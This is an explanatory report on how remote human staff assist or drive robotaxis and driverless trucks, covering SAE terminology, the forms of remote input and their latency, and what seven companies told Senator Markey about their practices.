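# Remote human guidance of driverless vehicles: setting behaviour instead of deciding each case

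## What remote humans do for driverless vehicles

Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks employ people in remote centres to help when a vehicle's software cannot decide what to do. For example, a driverless car may reach a junction where the traffic signals have lost power. It stops and sends a message over the mobile network, and a person at the centre looks through its cameras. That person could drive the car across using a steering wheel on the desk, or check the car's plan and approve this one crossing. The person could also tell the car to treat every unpowered signal it meets that night as a four-way stop, without asking again, so that it takes turns with other vehicles in order of arrival.

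A remote person can get the car across the dark junction by steering it, approving its move or giving it an instruction. The person has to steer or approve again at the next dark junction, whereas an instruction still applies there. If the person gives the instruction to the whole fleet, no other car has to wait for an answer either, but every car will follow it even if it is bad.

The US robotaxi company Waymo designs its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but a car may still request what Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) calls a "confirmation check". After a large blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, the company began sending its whole fleet information about outages so that cars could cross these junctions more decisively. The International Energy Agency counted only about 8,000 commercial robotaxis in roughly 20 cities, but their number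 had more than doubled in a year, according to *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026).

### Who is driving

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016. SAE, an association of engineers, wrote it jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. The document imposes no requirements, but companies and other standards bodies rely on its definitions.

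An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. This task is the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It excludes choosing a destination and deciding when to set off, which SAE counts as strategic functions, so a person who dispatches a car to the airport is not driving it.

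Driverless taxis and trucks are Level 4 on SAE's scale of 0 to 5. A Level 4 ADS works only within its operational design domain, the conditions its maker designed it for, such as certain streets, speeds, hours or weather. Inside that domain it performs the whole dynamic driving task and also the fallback, which is the response when something breaks or the vehicle is about to leave the domain. At Level 3, a human has to be ready to perform the fallback.

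A Level 4 fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Under SAE's definition, the vehicle can stop on the shoulder or in its lane of travel. Stopping in a live lane may be the least risky option available and still obstruct traffic, which is a large part of why fleets want a human who can get the vehicle moving again.

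SAE defines remote assistance as information or advice that a distant human gives a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. An event prompts the help, and the ADS performs the complete dynamic driving task throughout. In remote driving, a distant human performs part or all of that task in real time. A remote driver watches for hazards and has the authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed. At the dark junction, the person with the steering wheel is a remote driver, and the person who approves the crossing is giving remote assistance.

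The line between remote assistance and remote driving is not sharp. Planning a manoeuvre belongs to the dynamic driving task, yet in SAE's first example of remote assistance a person gives the vehicle a new path around roadworks, and a path is a good part of a manoeuvre plan. The example still counts as assistance because the ADS drives the path itself and has to respond to whatever turns up on it. A proposal from United Nations rule-makers, which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, similarly covers cases where the ADS needs support for "tactical functions" while it continues to perform the entire driving task. A person can therefore shape a vehicle's route quite heavily without becoming its driver, as long as the ADS controls the motion and handles hazards in real time.

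A vehicle that calls on remote humans can count as Level 4 as long as they only assist it. If the design relies even occasionally on a remote person to perform the fallback, SAE classifies it as Level 3. How often the vehicle gets advice does not affect its level.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, draws on an inquiry into seven US companies and argues that frequent remote help would undermine their claims about autonomy. Under SAE's definitions, frequent help does not change a vehicle's level of automation, because the level describes a division of roles and the manufacturer assigns it according to the design. But the senator's office has a point about the word "autonomous", which SAE itself declines to use for vehicles, partly because a system that depends on outside entities for important functions is better described as cooperative.

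Other terms are confusing too. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) uses "teleoperation" for everything from remote driving to monitoring alone. SAE avoids the word because the literature uses it inconsistently. The companies tend to use it to mean remote driving, which most of them deny doing. Their usage is recorded in a set of letters to Senator Markey from February and March 2026. The set opens with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), written for the driverless-truck company Aurora, and also includes answers from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Aurora calls the remote agent, the person who gives remote assistance, a "specialist", and Zoox uses "tactician" for much the same job.

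### Why driverless vehicles still need people

Roadworks are the usual example of when a driverless vehicle requests help. Cones in an odd pattern may close a lane or shift it sideways. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response*, a car sends a remote agent a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. Aurora's trucks send requests about unusual road closures.

A sensor can measure an object accurately without identifying it. SAE's example is a vehicle that stops for something in its lane that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. A human driver makes that judgement almost without noticing. For an ADS that cannot make it, stopping is sensible because driving into the wrong object is far worse than waiting.

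Driverless vehicles also have to respond to people directing traffic. An officer's hand signals override the lights and lane markings, and they vary from officer to officer. The vehicles have become better at this, and Waymo lists obeying a crossing guard among the common situations its cars handle alone. The company's examples of a remote agent at work still include scenes with an active emergency vehicle.

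When a Motional vehicle meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area, it stops and sends a remote agent a request with a proposed plan. The agent may approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blockage, though blocked lanes often clear if the vehicle waits.

In some of these cases, the vehicle needs permission more than it needs help understanding the situation. May Mobility's letter to the senator explained that its agents approve driving choices that the vehicle has proposed and that may take it outside its pre-approved behaviour. The check at a dark signal looks like another example, since the car already has the right rule and Waymo introduced the check as a precaution during its early deployment. This difference matters because a company can remove a permission step by changing its policy, whereas a vehicle that mistakes a bag for a boulder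 needs better perception.

Vehicles can need remote help both at the limits of their operational design domain and inside it. Majstorović and colleagues describe remote support as a response to reaching those limits, but SAE's roadworks example falls within the domain. A domain defined as "these streets, at these speeds, in dry weather" includes many situations that no engineer listed, and a car can meet one on a route it has driven many times.

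Vehicles differ in what they do while waiting for help. Fortune (2025) reported that automated vehicles generally stop when they are unsure. Guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group linked to SAE, is based on that pattern. When a vehicle meets circumstances that its automated driving system (ADS) was not designed to handle, it enters a minimal risk condition and can then request help (AVSC, 2023). According to Waymo's letter, its ADS sends requests even when it could confidently proceed, keeps driving on its own judgement in the meantime, and resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. A count of Waymo's requests would therefore overstate how often its cars are stuck, and would not be comparable with a count from a company whose vehicles ask only after stopping.

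The reasons vehicles ask for help also change as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles. By March 2026 the share was about 6%, after the company improved lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres. Motional did not publish the total number of interactions, so these shares don't indicate how much human help its vehicles need today.

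### One case or every case

A case-by-case intervention is a human decision that settles one situation for one vehicle, such as approving a single crossing. A standing instruction is a behaviour that a human sets once and the ADS applies to every matching situation until the instruction expires or someone withdraws it. An example is "Treat dark signals as four-way stops until six in the morning", sent to every car in the city.

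These are the two ends of a range, with other options between them. An agent might clear one car to cross all the dark junctions on its present route, or clear all the cars in one district to do so for an hour. An answer given to one car can also help others. When an agent confirms that a row of cones closes the left lane, the lane is closed for the next car as well. If the company passes that answer on, the agent's half-minute of work might serve fifty vehicles instead of one.

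The standard definitions of remote assistance fit help with a single event better than they fit standing instructions. In J3016, SAE International says that remote assistance may include giving the ADS "revised goals and/or tasks", which comes close to a standing instruction, and the British Standards Institution adopted almost the same wording in its vocabulary, BSI (2023). But both define assistance as event-driven, and an instruction about dark traffic signals that reaches a car before it has met one is not a response to any event the car has encountered. J3016 has no separate term for that kind of input.

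A standing instruction, unlike a single approval, also requires somebody to describe the situations it covers precisely enough for the ADS to recognise them. A person approving one crossing can see that the signals are dark and that no police officer is standing in the junction. Someone writing a rule for all dark signals has to allow in advance for the officer, and for a working signal hidden by a parked lorry.

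### Human time, and what it is for

Whether a driverless fleet saves labour or just moves it elsewhere depends on how much human time each vehicle uses. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one agent to about 43 vehicles. The company provides more than 400,000 rides each week, so agents' on-duty time averages less than two minutes per ride, including the time they spend waiting for work.

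Averages like this don't show peak demand. One agent can serve 43 cars only while the cars need help at different times, and a power cut makes them need it at the same time. Suppose a hundred cars each meet ten junctions where the traffic lights are out in one evening, and each approval takes an agent 20 seconds. The approvals alone would take more than five and a half hours of work, nearly all of it spent on the same question. Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation with real figures, because all seven refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their agents step in.

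The other distinction is between decisions that protect people and decisions that only keep the vehicle moving. Much of the industry's case relies on describing remote decisions as the second kind. In the trade press, AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* presents remote assistants as a source of operational efficiency, since they spare the fleet the cost and delay of sending someone to a stranded car. Waymo told the senator that its requests are not meant to help with real-time collision avoidance, which the ADS handles alone. BSI also excludes immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance, though it says that assistance supports safety, comfort and trip continuation.

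All seven companies gave assurances that, in effect, the ADS would reject a wrong answer from a remote agent, and a late answer would only delay the vehicle by some minutes. Senator Markey's office countered with a case from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The agent had only supplied information, which is all that remote assistance involves by definition.

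At the dark junction, if the agent is slow to respond, the car blocks the road, perhaps with an ambulance behind it. If the agent misreads the picture and approves, the car pulls out when it should have waited, and the ADS and the other drivers then have to prevent a collision.

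## Forms of human input, from steering to standing instructions

The harm a slow or mistaken answer can do depends on which part of the driving the remote person has taken over. In their 2022 survey, Majstorović and colleagues sorted the methods researchers had tried by where each one enters the vehicle's software, which works in three stages. Sensing turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects and a map of free space. Planning selects a behaviour, such as waiting or going round, then a path along the ground, and then a trajectory, which is the path with a speed at every point. Acting converts the trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking. A remote driver can replace all three stages, while a remote agent may contribute to only one.

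Suppose a storm brings down a large branch on a street with one lane in each direction, blocking a driverless car's lane. A solid line runs down the middle, a low pavement lies to the right, and traffic is coming the other way. The car stops short of the branch and requests remote guidance.

### Steering and pedals

In direct control, the car streams its sensor data over the mobile network, and the remote driver sends back the steering angle, pedal positions, gear changes and commands for the horn and wipers. The automated driving system (ADS) doesn't have to compute anything, so the method works even if the car's perception or planning has failed completely. To get around the branch, the remote driver reverses a little, checks the oncoming lane on a screen, steers across the line and steers back.

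The remote driver is fully occupied from the takeover until the automated driving system (ADS) resumes, and has to know when to hand back control. In interviews for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), one expert stressed that the vehicle has to notify the remote driver when it can drive itself again.

Delay hurts direct control more than any other form of input. The remote driver sees a slightly old picture, and the steering command takes more time to reach the car. If the two delays add up to a quarter of a second, the car travels about 3.4 metres at 30 mph, or 1.1 metres at 10 mph, not counting the driver's reaction time.

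In 1997, Bensoussan and Parent steered an urban vehicle by joystick, using a camera and ultrasound sensors, but had trouble with delay and a poor sense of the car's surroundings. Later groups built displays that predict where the car and other moving objects will be, and worked out how a car could stop safely if the connection failed. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 report by Mary Cummings and others, who considered it unsafe to make a remote person take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds. On that view, remote driving is suitable for vehicles moving at less than 10 mph or already stopped on the shoulder.

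In shared control, the remote driver still uses a wheel and pedals, but a controller in the car overrides any command that would cause an imminent collision or take the car off the road. This requires the car's perception to work. Anderson and colleagues tested a version with human operators and a real vehicle, in which the controller took more control of the steering as the risk rose. A car with shared control could not find its own way round the branch, but it could brake for a cyclist the remote driver had missed. The remote driver still has to stay engaged for the whole manoeuvre.

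### Drawing the route

In trajectory guidance, the remote operator sends a path with a speed at each point, and the car steers itself along it. The operator still does all the perceiving and planning, so Majstorović and colleagues class this as remote driving. But the car makes the rapid corrections that keep it on the path, which are the part of driving that suffers most from delay. Early versions were awkward. In one that Gnatzig and colleagues described in 2012, the operator used a joystick or steering wheel to lay down segments a few metres long, and the car stopped if it reached the end of one before the next arrived.

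Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2024), in *Trajectory Guidance*, replaced the joystick with a mouse and keyboard so that the operator could plan a longer stretch at once. The operator clicks waypoints on a display of the scene. Software fits a smooth curve through them and adds a speed profile that rises, holds steady and falls, within limits on acceleration. The vehicle checks that it can follow the trajectory. The operator then looks at the traffic again, approves or discards the trajectory, and watches the car drive it with an emergency stop button within reach.

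They tested the system at a public demonstration on the Aldenhoven test track in Germany, where a prototype taxi carried visitors around a 1.1 km circuit built to resemble city streets. At a mock construction site, the car stopped and requested a takeover. One experienced operator guided it through this stretch of about 60 metres in fourteen runs, the first seven with a steering wheel and pedals and the other seven by clicking six or seven waypoints per run.

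Direct control took 56.7 seconds on average. Trajectory guidance took 72.6 seconds, or 28% longer, with 21.4 seconds of planning and 51.2 seconds of driving. The driving alone was about 10% quicker than under direct control, even though the clicked paths were longer and kept further from the obstacles. Both totals leave out the 35.7 seconds that the car needed, on average, to hand over control. With the handover included, a passenger would have waited about 17% longer under trajectory guidance than under direct control.

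A test with one operator can't show how people in general would perform, and the runs with waypoints always came second, after seven runs of practice on the course. Majstorovic and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They did not vary the delay in the link, so the expected advantage over direct control on a poor connection is inferred from the design, not measured. Drawing a route doesn't necessarily save labour, as the operator was busy for the full 72.6 seconds because someone had to watch the car as it drove. At the fallen branch, the operator could click a path across the centre line and back in about 20 seconds, but would then have to press the stop button if a van appeared in the oncoming lane.

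Waypoint guidance looks almost the same to the remote person, who again clicks points on an image or a map but sends no speeds. The car's own planner sets the speed, avoids obstacles and may depart somewhat from the clicked line. At the branch, the human decides that the car should cross the centre line and roughly where, but leaves the timing to the ADS, which waits if a van appears.

Majstorović and colleagues class waypoint guidance as remote assistance. It tolerates delay much better than steering does, but the ride is jerky if the operator has to keep adding points. The operator could in principle leave after confirming the route, but the experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* described the operator as monitoring the car while it follows the route. Once the car detects that it is back on its original course, it resumes driving itself. One expert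 suggested marking the point for this switch in the route.

Whether an input counts as remote driving or remote assistance depends on what the car handles itself. Colley and colleagues had people draw trajectories with a mouse and classed this as remote assistance, partly because the simulated car controlled its own speed and avoided collisions. The same mouse movement could count as remote driving if the human, rather than the ADS, were responsible for avoiding collisions.

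### Choosing a path the vehicle has computed

The ADS can also work out several paths and let a person choose between them. Hosseini and colleagues introduced this approach in 2014, with software that grew a branching tree of possible routes through the free space around the car, grouped similar routes and showed the operator the best of each group. Majstorović and Diermeyer (2023) pointed out in *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* that this software had no information about where the car was going. Their own method includes the destination and starts from a common situation in which the car is stuck because a way round exists but lies outside its operational design domain.

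The software first adds the obstacle to the car's detailed map. It then temporarily opens areas and manoeuvres that the car may not normally use: bus driveways, parking areas, pavements, unpaved ground and crossing a solid line. It searches for routes with the lowest total cost, where the cost of going from map segment $i$ to segment $j$ is

$$c(i,j) = w_1\,d(i,j) + \frac{w_2}{p(i)}$$

Here $d(i,j)$ is the distance, $p(i)$ is a preference value that is higher for more acceptable surfaces and manoeuvres, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much each term counts. The software usually keeps the three best routes, because more would burden the operator. A second program turns these routes into curves a car can physically drive, which may include reversing. The operator sees each path with a list of the rules it would relax, and picks a path.

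In their simulations, Majstorović and Diermeyer ranked the exceptions in the order given above, with crossing a solid line last. Suppose the preference values run from 5 for a bus driveway down to 1 for a solid line, $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 30$, and each way round the branch is a single segment. A 34-metre route over the pavement has a total of 34 + 30/3 = 44, and a 30-metre route across the centre line has a total of 30 + 30/1 = 60. The software would recommend the pavement because it has the lower total. Most human drivers would wait for a gap and cross the line, and an operator who sees people walking on the pavement would choose that too.

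Oddly, the formula also adds the preference values when a segment needs two exceptions. A segment that involves both the pavement and the solid line gets 3 + 1 = 4, so its penalty is lower than for the same length of pavement alone. Adding the penalties instead would avoid this.

Under this scheme, the car remains responsible for driving and safety, and the human takes responsibility for the legality of leaving the car's normal domain. Majstorović and Diermeyer ran the method in two simulators on fairly simple scenes. In one test, it found two paths around an obstacle and recommended the one across a parking area. They expected choosing a path to be quicker and less stressful than drawing one, but had not yet tried the method with operators.

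Colley and colleagues compared drawing a trajectory, placing waypoints and choosing among proposed paths. In their study, 23 people aged 18 to 28 with no experience of remote operation guided simulated cars through motorway roadworks. Each person used all three methods with one, two, three and four cars requesting help at once. They had two minutes to get all the cars through.

Participants rated choosing a path the most usable method, giving it an average of 82.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, against 65.2 for waypoints and 58.5 for drawing. They also rated its workload lowest, at 6.1 on a 20-point scale, against 8.0 for waypoints and 9.7 for drawing. Cars stayed closer to the middle of their lanes when people chose paths. The gap widened as requests piled up, and with four cars waiting, people who had to draw missed far more requests than people who only had to choose. Part of the reason is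 that, at the default zoom, getting one car through the roadworks took at least ten drawn paths or seven sets of waypoints, but only three choices.

The comparison favoured path choice by always offering at least one workable path in the simulator. A real car that has stopped because it can't interpret a scene may offer three bad ones. Colley and colleagues therefore recommend path choice as the default, with waypoints as the fallback when no proposed path works. Their comparison also left out communication delay. Delay should matter little for path choice, since the human sends one selection and the ADS handles the motion, though the scene can change while the person is deciding.

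In the smallest version of this, the human approves or rejects a single plan. At the branch, the car may already have computed a safe path over the centre line and need only permission to use it.

### Correcting what the vehicle perceives

Sometimes the plan is fine but the car is wrong about what is in the road. In 2021, Feiler and Diermeyer proposed letting a human correct its perception directly. The operator sees the car's list of objects and map of free space in three dimensions, with the camera video laid over them. The operator then outlines the doubtful object and marks the area as free or blocked. If that clears the car's intended path, the ADS continues with its own planning, without further human input.

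This would help if the storm had dropped leafy twigs and the car had mistaken them for a solid barrier. The operator would mark the twigs as passable, and the car would drive over them without crossing the centre line. The large branch would still block the car because it is a real obstacle. Majstorović and colleagues assume that the operator's workload is lower than with the other methods, because the person does no planning or control. They also mention a demonstration in which the US robotaxi company Zoox showed both waypoint guidance and this kind of correction on the streets of San Francisco.

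A delay of a second makes little difference to twigs lying on the road. But if an agent wrongly marks an obstacle as free space, the mistake can be more serious than placing a waypoint on top of it, because the error goes into the car's own map of obstacles, which should otherwise prevent a collision. Designers also have to decide whether the mark applies only to the twigs or to anything that later enters the outlined area, such as a child.

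### Commands and answers

A command is an item from a fixed list, such as "bypass from left". The human chooses the manoeuvre, and the ADS works out the path, speed and timing. At the branch, the human only needs time to understand the scene and press a button. A short delay does no harm, because the car still waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic.

None of the survey's six groups of methods covers commands like these, but companies use them. According to Tesla's letter to Senator Markey, its remote staff can make a car creep a short distance forwards or backwards, lock its doors, restart its systems or change its destination. Passenger support staff may have commands too. Smith's *Comparing Robotaxis* describes a Waymo support agent who could direct a car to pull over but could not open its windows.

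A list of commands covers only the situations its designers thought of. Colley and colleagues left out buttons such as "switch lane" because they wanted methods that would work where lanes are unclear, as they often are at roadworks. If the only way past the branch is over the low pavement and no command allows that, the agent needs another tool.

Answering a factual question leaves even more to the ADS. The car might send a picture with the question "Is this lane blocked?", and the agent would choose yes or no. If the answer is yes, the ADS decides whether to go round, wait for the road to clear or take another street. Answering takes the agent a few seconds. In its letter, Waymo described tasks ranging from checking whether a car is occupied or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

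A slow answer is often harmless. When a Waymo car detects a collision, it alerts a human to confirm the collision, but the ADS is designed to pull over whether or not the confirmation arrives. A wrong answer can still matter a great deal, as it did when a Waymo car passed the stopped school bus. The agent supplies only one fact, but the ADS may base its whole decision on it.

### Instructions that outlast one case

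A standing instruction needs a condition, a behaviour, an area and an end time. For the storm, it might read: "Until six this evening, in the northern district, if a fallen branch blocks your lane and the oncoming lane is clear, pass it on the left, crossing a solid line if necessary." The ADS has to recognise the branch, judge the gap and carry out the manoeuvre.

The human writes the instruction before the event and checks afterwards that it still makes sense. One instruction can lead to hundreds of crossings that no human looks at.

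A standing instruction reaches the car before the car reaches a fallen branch, so the usual delay in the link doesn't matter. A lost connection can matter more, because a car that never receives the withdrawal of an instruction keeps following it. The danger depends partly on the wording. "Cross the centre line outside number 40" becomes dangerous as soon as a crew clears the road. An instruction to cross only when a branch fills the lane no longer applies once the road is clear, but it relies on the car to recognise branches correctly.

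None of the seven companies that wrote to Senator Markey listed standing instructions among the tasks of its remote agents. Motional described a slower way to turn individual decisions into general behaviour, by using path plans that a human has reviewed as training data for the ADS. This should reduce requests over time and spread what one car has learned to the rest. An agent's answer at the branch might then help every car, but only after a later software update, which is too late for the cars approaching the same branch that afternoon.

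### What the companies allow

All seven companies except Tesla told the senator in February and March 2026 that their remote staff do not drive the vehicles.

| Company | Can a remote person drive the vehicle? | What else the person may send |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Advice, changes of path, short nudges, new destinations or waypoints |
| Waymo | No, but a tool can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | Answers to questions, suggested paths |
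| Motional | No | Approval of a plan, an alternative path, a direction to move or stop |
| May Mobility | No | Approval of the vehicle's proposal, or a suggestion |
| Zoox | No | An assessment of the scene, a suggested path |
| Nuro | No | "Limited, structured input" |
| Aurora | No | Information or advice |

Tesla permits direct control only after staff have tried every other option. They can take over only at 2 mph or less, and the software caps the speed at 10 mph, the same limit that Cummings and others proposed for remote takeovers. In the letter describing these limits, Tesla also gave a stricter rule, under which direct input starts only from a standstill. The system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health before it accepts commands.

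Waymo's tool is for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward a short distance, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic. As of February 2026, the company had never used the tool outside training. Because of its low speed and fixed steering, the tool is closer to Tesla's short nudges than to driving remotely with a wheel and pedals. Waymo's agents can use only the tools they are certified to use, and a team based in the United States handles the most complex tasks.

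The case for Tesla's approach is that some cars will stop in dangerous places and milder methods won't move them. Tesla argued that direct control lets it move such a car promptly instead of waiting for first responders or its own field staff. This is consistent with researchers' findings that choosing a path for a car works only if the car can perceive and plan. A car that has lost those abilities can only be steered or towed. Motional accepts a possible delay instead. If its agents can't resolve a situation remotely, the vehicle stays in a minimal risk condition and the company may send someone to it.

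The case against remote driving is partly about security. Interiano wrote that Aurora's trucks have no remote control of steering, braking or acceleration, so neither the company's staff nor outsiders could drive one from a distance. Tesla does allow remote driving, and relies on encryption, hardware-based log-ins and a 10 mph speed limit to protect it. Driving at 10 mph would also be less useful for a truck on a motorway than for a taxi on a city street.

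"No remote driving" covers very different amounts of human influence, from approving the vehicle's own proposal to suggesting a different path. At the fallen branch, one company's agent might press "yes" while another's planned the whole route around it, and both companies could truthfully say that the ADS did the driving. Aurora's "information or advice" and Nuro's "structured input" are too general to show where their agents fall in this range.

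In China, Baidu has used remote driving more openly. In a company release (PR Newswire, 2020), Baidu described its 5G Remote Driving Service as a backup for exceptional emergencies, with operators who had each completed more than 1,000 hours of training. Smith, who rode in Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan in early 2025, reports that when the ADS needs help, a remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates using controls like those in a car. On one ride, the taxi got stuck between two streams of merging traffic, and Smith suspects that a remote driver got it out. Smith could not tell whether a human had driven on any of the trips.

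Another Chinese operator, Pony.ai, advertises an "autonomous remote assistance platform" in *Robotaxi*, but the phrase does not specify which of these inputs its staff can use.

Baidu classifies Apollo Go as Level 4, which is correct only if the car can reach a minimal risk condition when the remote driver fails to respond. Smith does not know whether it can. Smith applies the same test to Waymo, whose cars receive only advice, and argues that a car might belong at Level 3 if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

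## How a vehicle asks for help and checks the answer

Suppose a driverless taxi turns into a narrow street and comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. The van's driver might return in ten seconds, or might be carrying furniture upstairs. The taxi can measure the van precisely and still be unable to determine whether to wait or go round it. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) mentions that a remote human can judge whether a stopped car will stay or soon move off. To get that judgement, the taxi has to send a request to the right person, wait for that person to look and reply, and then check the reply against the street, which may have changed in the meantime.

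### Deciding to ask

The automated driving system (ADS) usually starts the exchange. In Motional's *Smart Choices* (2023), product manager Obinna Asinugo explained that a car may need help because a sensor is blocked or the only way forward would break a traffic rule, but that most of the time the stopped car has several options and can't choose one. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the company's trucks may also send a request when they detect conditions outside their operational design domain.

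A remote human can also start the exchange. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) counts help as remote assistance whether the vehicle requests it or the operator initiates it. Waymo's agents don't watch vehicles and only respond to requests, while Aurora's specialists monitor the trucks and may open a session themselves. According to Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026), either the car or an agent can start a minimal risk manoeuvre, the automatic manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition, if the car meets something outside its domain.

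Monitoring matters most when the ADS is wrong but not uncertain. If the taxi's software classifies the van as the last vehicle in a queue at a traffic light, the taxi will wait behind it and not request help. Motional partly addresses this by having its remote team respond when a car stops and does not move off again. That would help the taxi behind the van, but not a car that kept driving down the wrong lane.

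The companies also differ in what the vehicle does when it asks for help. A Motional car first makes a safe manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, and Motional told Senator Markey in a letter that most of its remote interactions happen at a standstill or very low speed. Aurora's trucks often move towards a minimal risk condition when they request help. Waymo's cars send requests while driving, even when the ADS could confidently proceed, and the ADS resolves most of them before an agent answers.

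A vehicle that asks for help early can get an answer before it has to stop. At 20 mph, a taxi that detects the van from 90 metres away has about ten seconds before it gets there, which is enough time for an agent who needs eight seconds to reply. A taxi that stops before sending its request keeps its passenger waiting for the whole eight seconds. However, asking early means that agents spend some of their time on questions the ADS no longer needs answered, because the van may drive off before they reply.

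Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, worked in a similar way in 2023. *The New York Times* had reported that Cruise's workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. According to Teslarati, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that the figure counted every session a car had opened. Cars often opened a session before they were certain to need help, and many sessions ended before a human looked at them. Many others were quick confirmations that it was safe to proceed.

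Vogt also said the cars received remote assistance for 2% to 4% of driving time, and the company told reporters that a session typically occurred every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo. If the cars averaged 10 mph, the average session lasted about 30 to 70 seconds. That is rather long for a quick confirmation, so a minority of long sessions probably took up much of the time.

### The question, the agent and the picture

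A Waymo car mostly communicates with its agents through questions and answers. For the van, it might send "Is this vehicle parked?" Cars from Motional and May Mobility send a proposed plan, such as passing on the left, for the agent to approve or replace. Motional's cars have usually worked out several plans before an agent connects.

A fact can be more useful to the vehicle than an approval. If the agent confirms that the van is parked, the ADS can wait for an oncoming car, try again, or choose another way round without asking again. If the agent approves only the pass on the left and that path then closes, the ADS may need to send a second request. However, an agent looking at a whole plan may notice a problem that a narrow question would not have revealed, such as a closed road beyond the van.

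According to Waymo, its agents can do more than answer questions: they can also indicate that a lane is closed, ask the car to use a particular lane and, in the most complex scenes, propose a path. One of Waymo's illustrations shows a car on a blocked, narrow street where a truck needs to get through. Waymo's cars don't normally use private driveways, but the agent's guidance helps the car make more room for the truck.

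The request then must reach someone who can handle it. Waymo's software matches it to an available agent with the right certification, so a person certified only to check whether a cabin is clean would not receive the question about the van. After replying, the agent returns to a general pool and may next help a car in another city. Tesla's remote staff watch a queue of requests, but software assigns the connections, so they can't choose which car to connect to. At Zoox, the request appears as a short message in a small coloured window at the side of the screen, and the agent can draw a new route with the mouse, according to a *New York Times* passage quoted in NextDraft's *Me and My RC*.

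The agent joins a scene that is already under way, so Waymo lets its agents rewind the camera feeds. Live video might show a stopped van, while a recording of the previous half-minute might show its driver getting out with a parcel. Waymo's agents also see a three-dimensional model of what the car has detected. Zoox gives its tacticians the car's view, its sound and its planned actions, while Motional limits its agents to sensors and cameras on the outside of the car.

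The three-dimensional model is built from the car's perception, so if the car has missed a cyclist, the cyclist is missing from the model too. An agent who looks only at the model will tend to accept the car's interpretation of the scene. The camera feeds give the agent a chance to notice errors in that interpretation, which is the main reason for having a human look.

### Transmission delay and response time

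Senator Edward J. Markey asked each company how long a vehicle waits until a human begins to deal with its request, and how long the vehicle takes to act on the human's input. Most of the answers covered only the one-way delay in sending information between vehicle and agent. The table combines figures from the letters with those that companies later gave to his office.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
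|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms to US centres, 250 ms to centres abroad | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms from agent to car | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

Motional's two figures probably differ because video travels one way and a short instruction travels the other. Waymo's figures are medians, so half its messages take longer. The numbers are therefore only roughly comparable, and none includes the time a person spends thinking.

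Waymo said the average time between the ADS sending a request and receiving the reply is "a matter of seconds", including transmission in both directions and the agent's review. In 2023, Motional also aimed for a reply within seconds, but warned that a difficult case might hold a car for a minute.

Most of the delay comes from the time the agent takes to respond. Suppose the software takes one second to find an agent for the taxi behind the van, and the agent takes six seconds to look at the scene and reply. With Waymo's US delay of 150 ms each way, the total is 7.3 seconds. With its overseas delay of 250 ms each way, it is 7.5 seconds. An agent who rewinds the video once more adds more than this 0.2-second difference.

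Waymo and the senator's office disagree about how much distance affects latency. Waymo argued that the route through the network matters much more than physical distance, because its US centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency to the vehicles. The senator's office replied that Waymo's overseas delay is two-thirds higher than its domestic one. Both observations are consistent with the speed of light in optical fibre, which is about 200 km per millisecond. At that speed, an extra 1,000 miles adds only about 8 ms, while a cable from California to the Philippines, at 11,000 km or more, adds at least 55 ms, over half of the extra 100 ms in Waymo's overseas delay. This extra delay matters much less for advice than it would for steering.

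Steering is a continuous loop. A remote driver sees the car drift left, turns the wheel right, watches the effect and straightens up. If the video is delayed, it still shows the drift after the car has begun to recover, so the driver turns further and the car overshoots. The driver then corrects the overshoot using video that is also out of date. Each command suits only the position and speed the car had when it sent the video.

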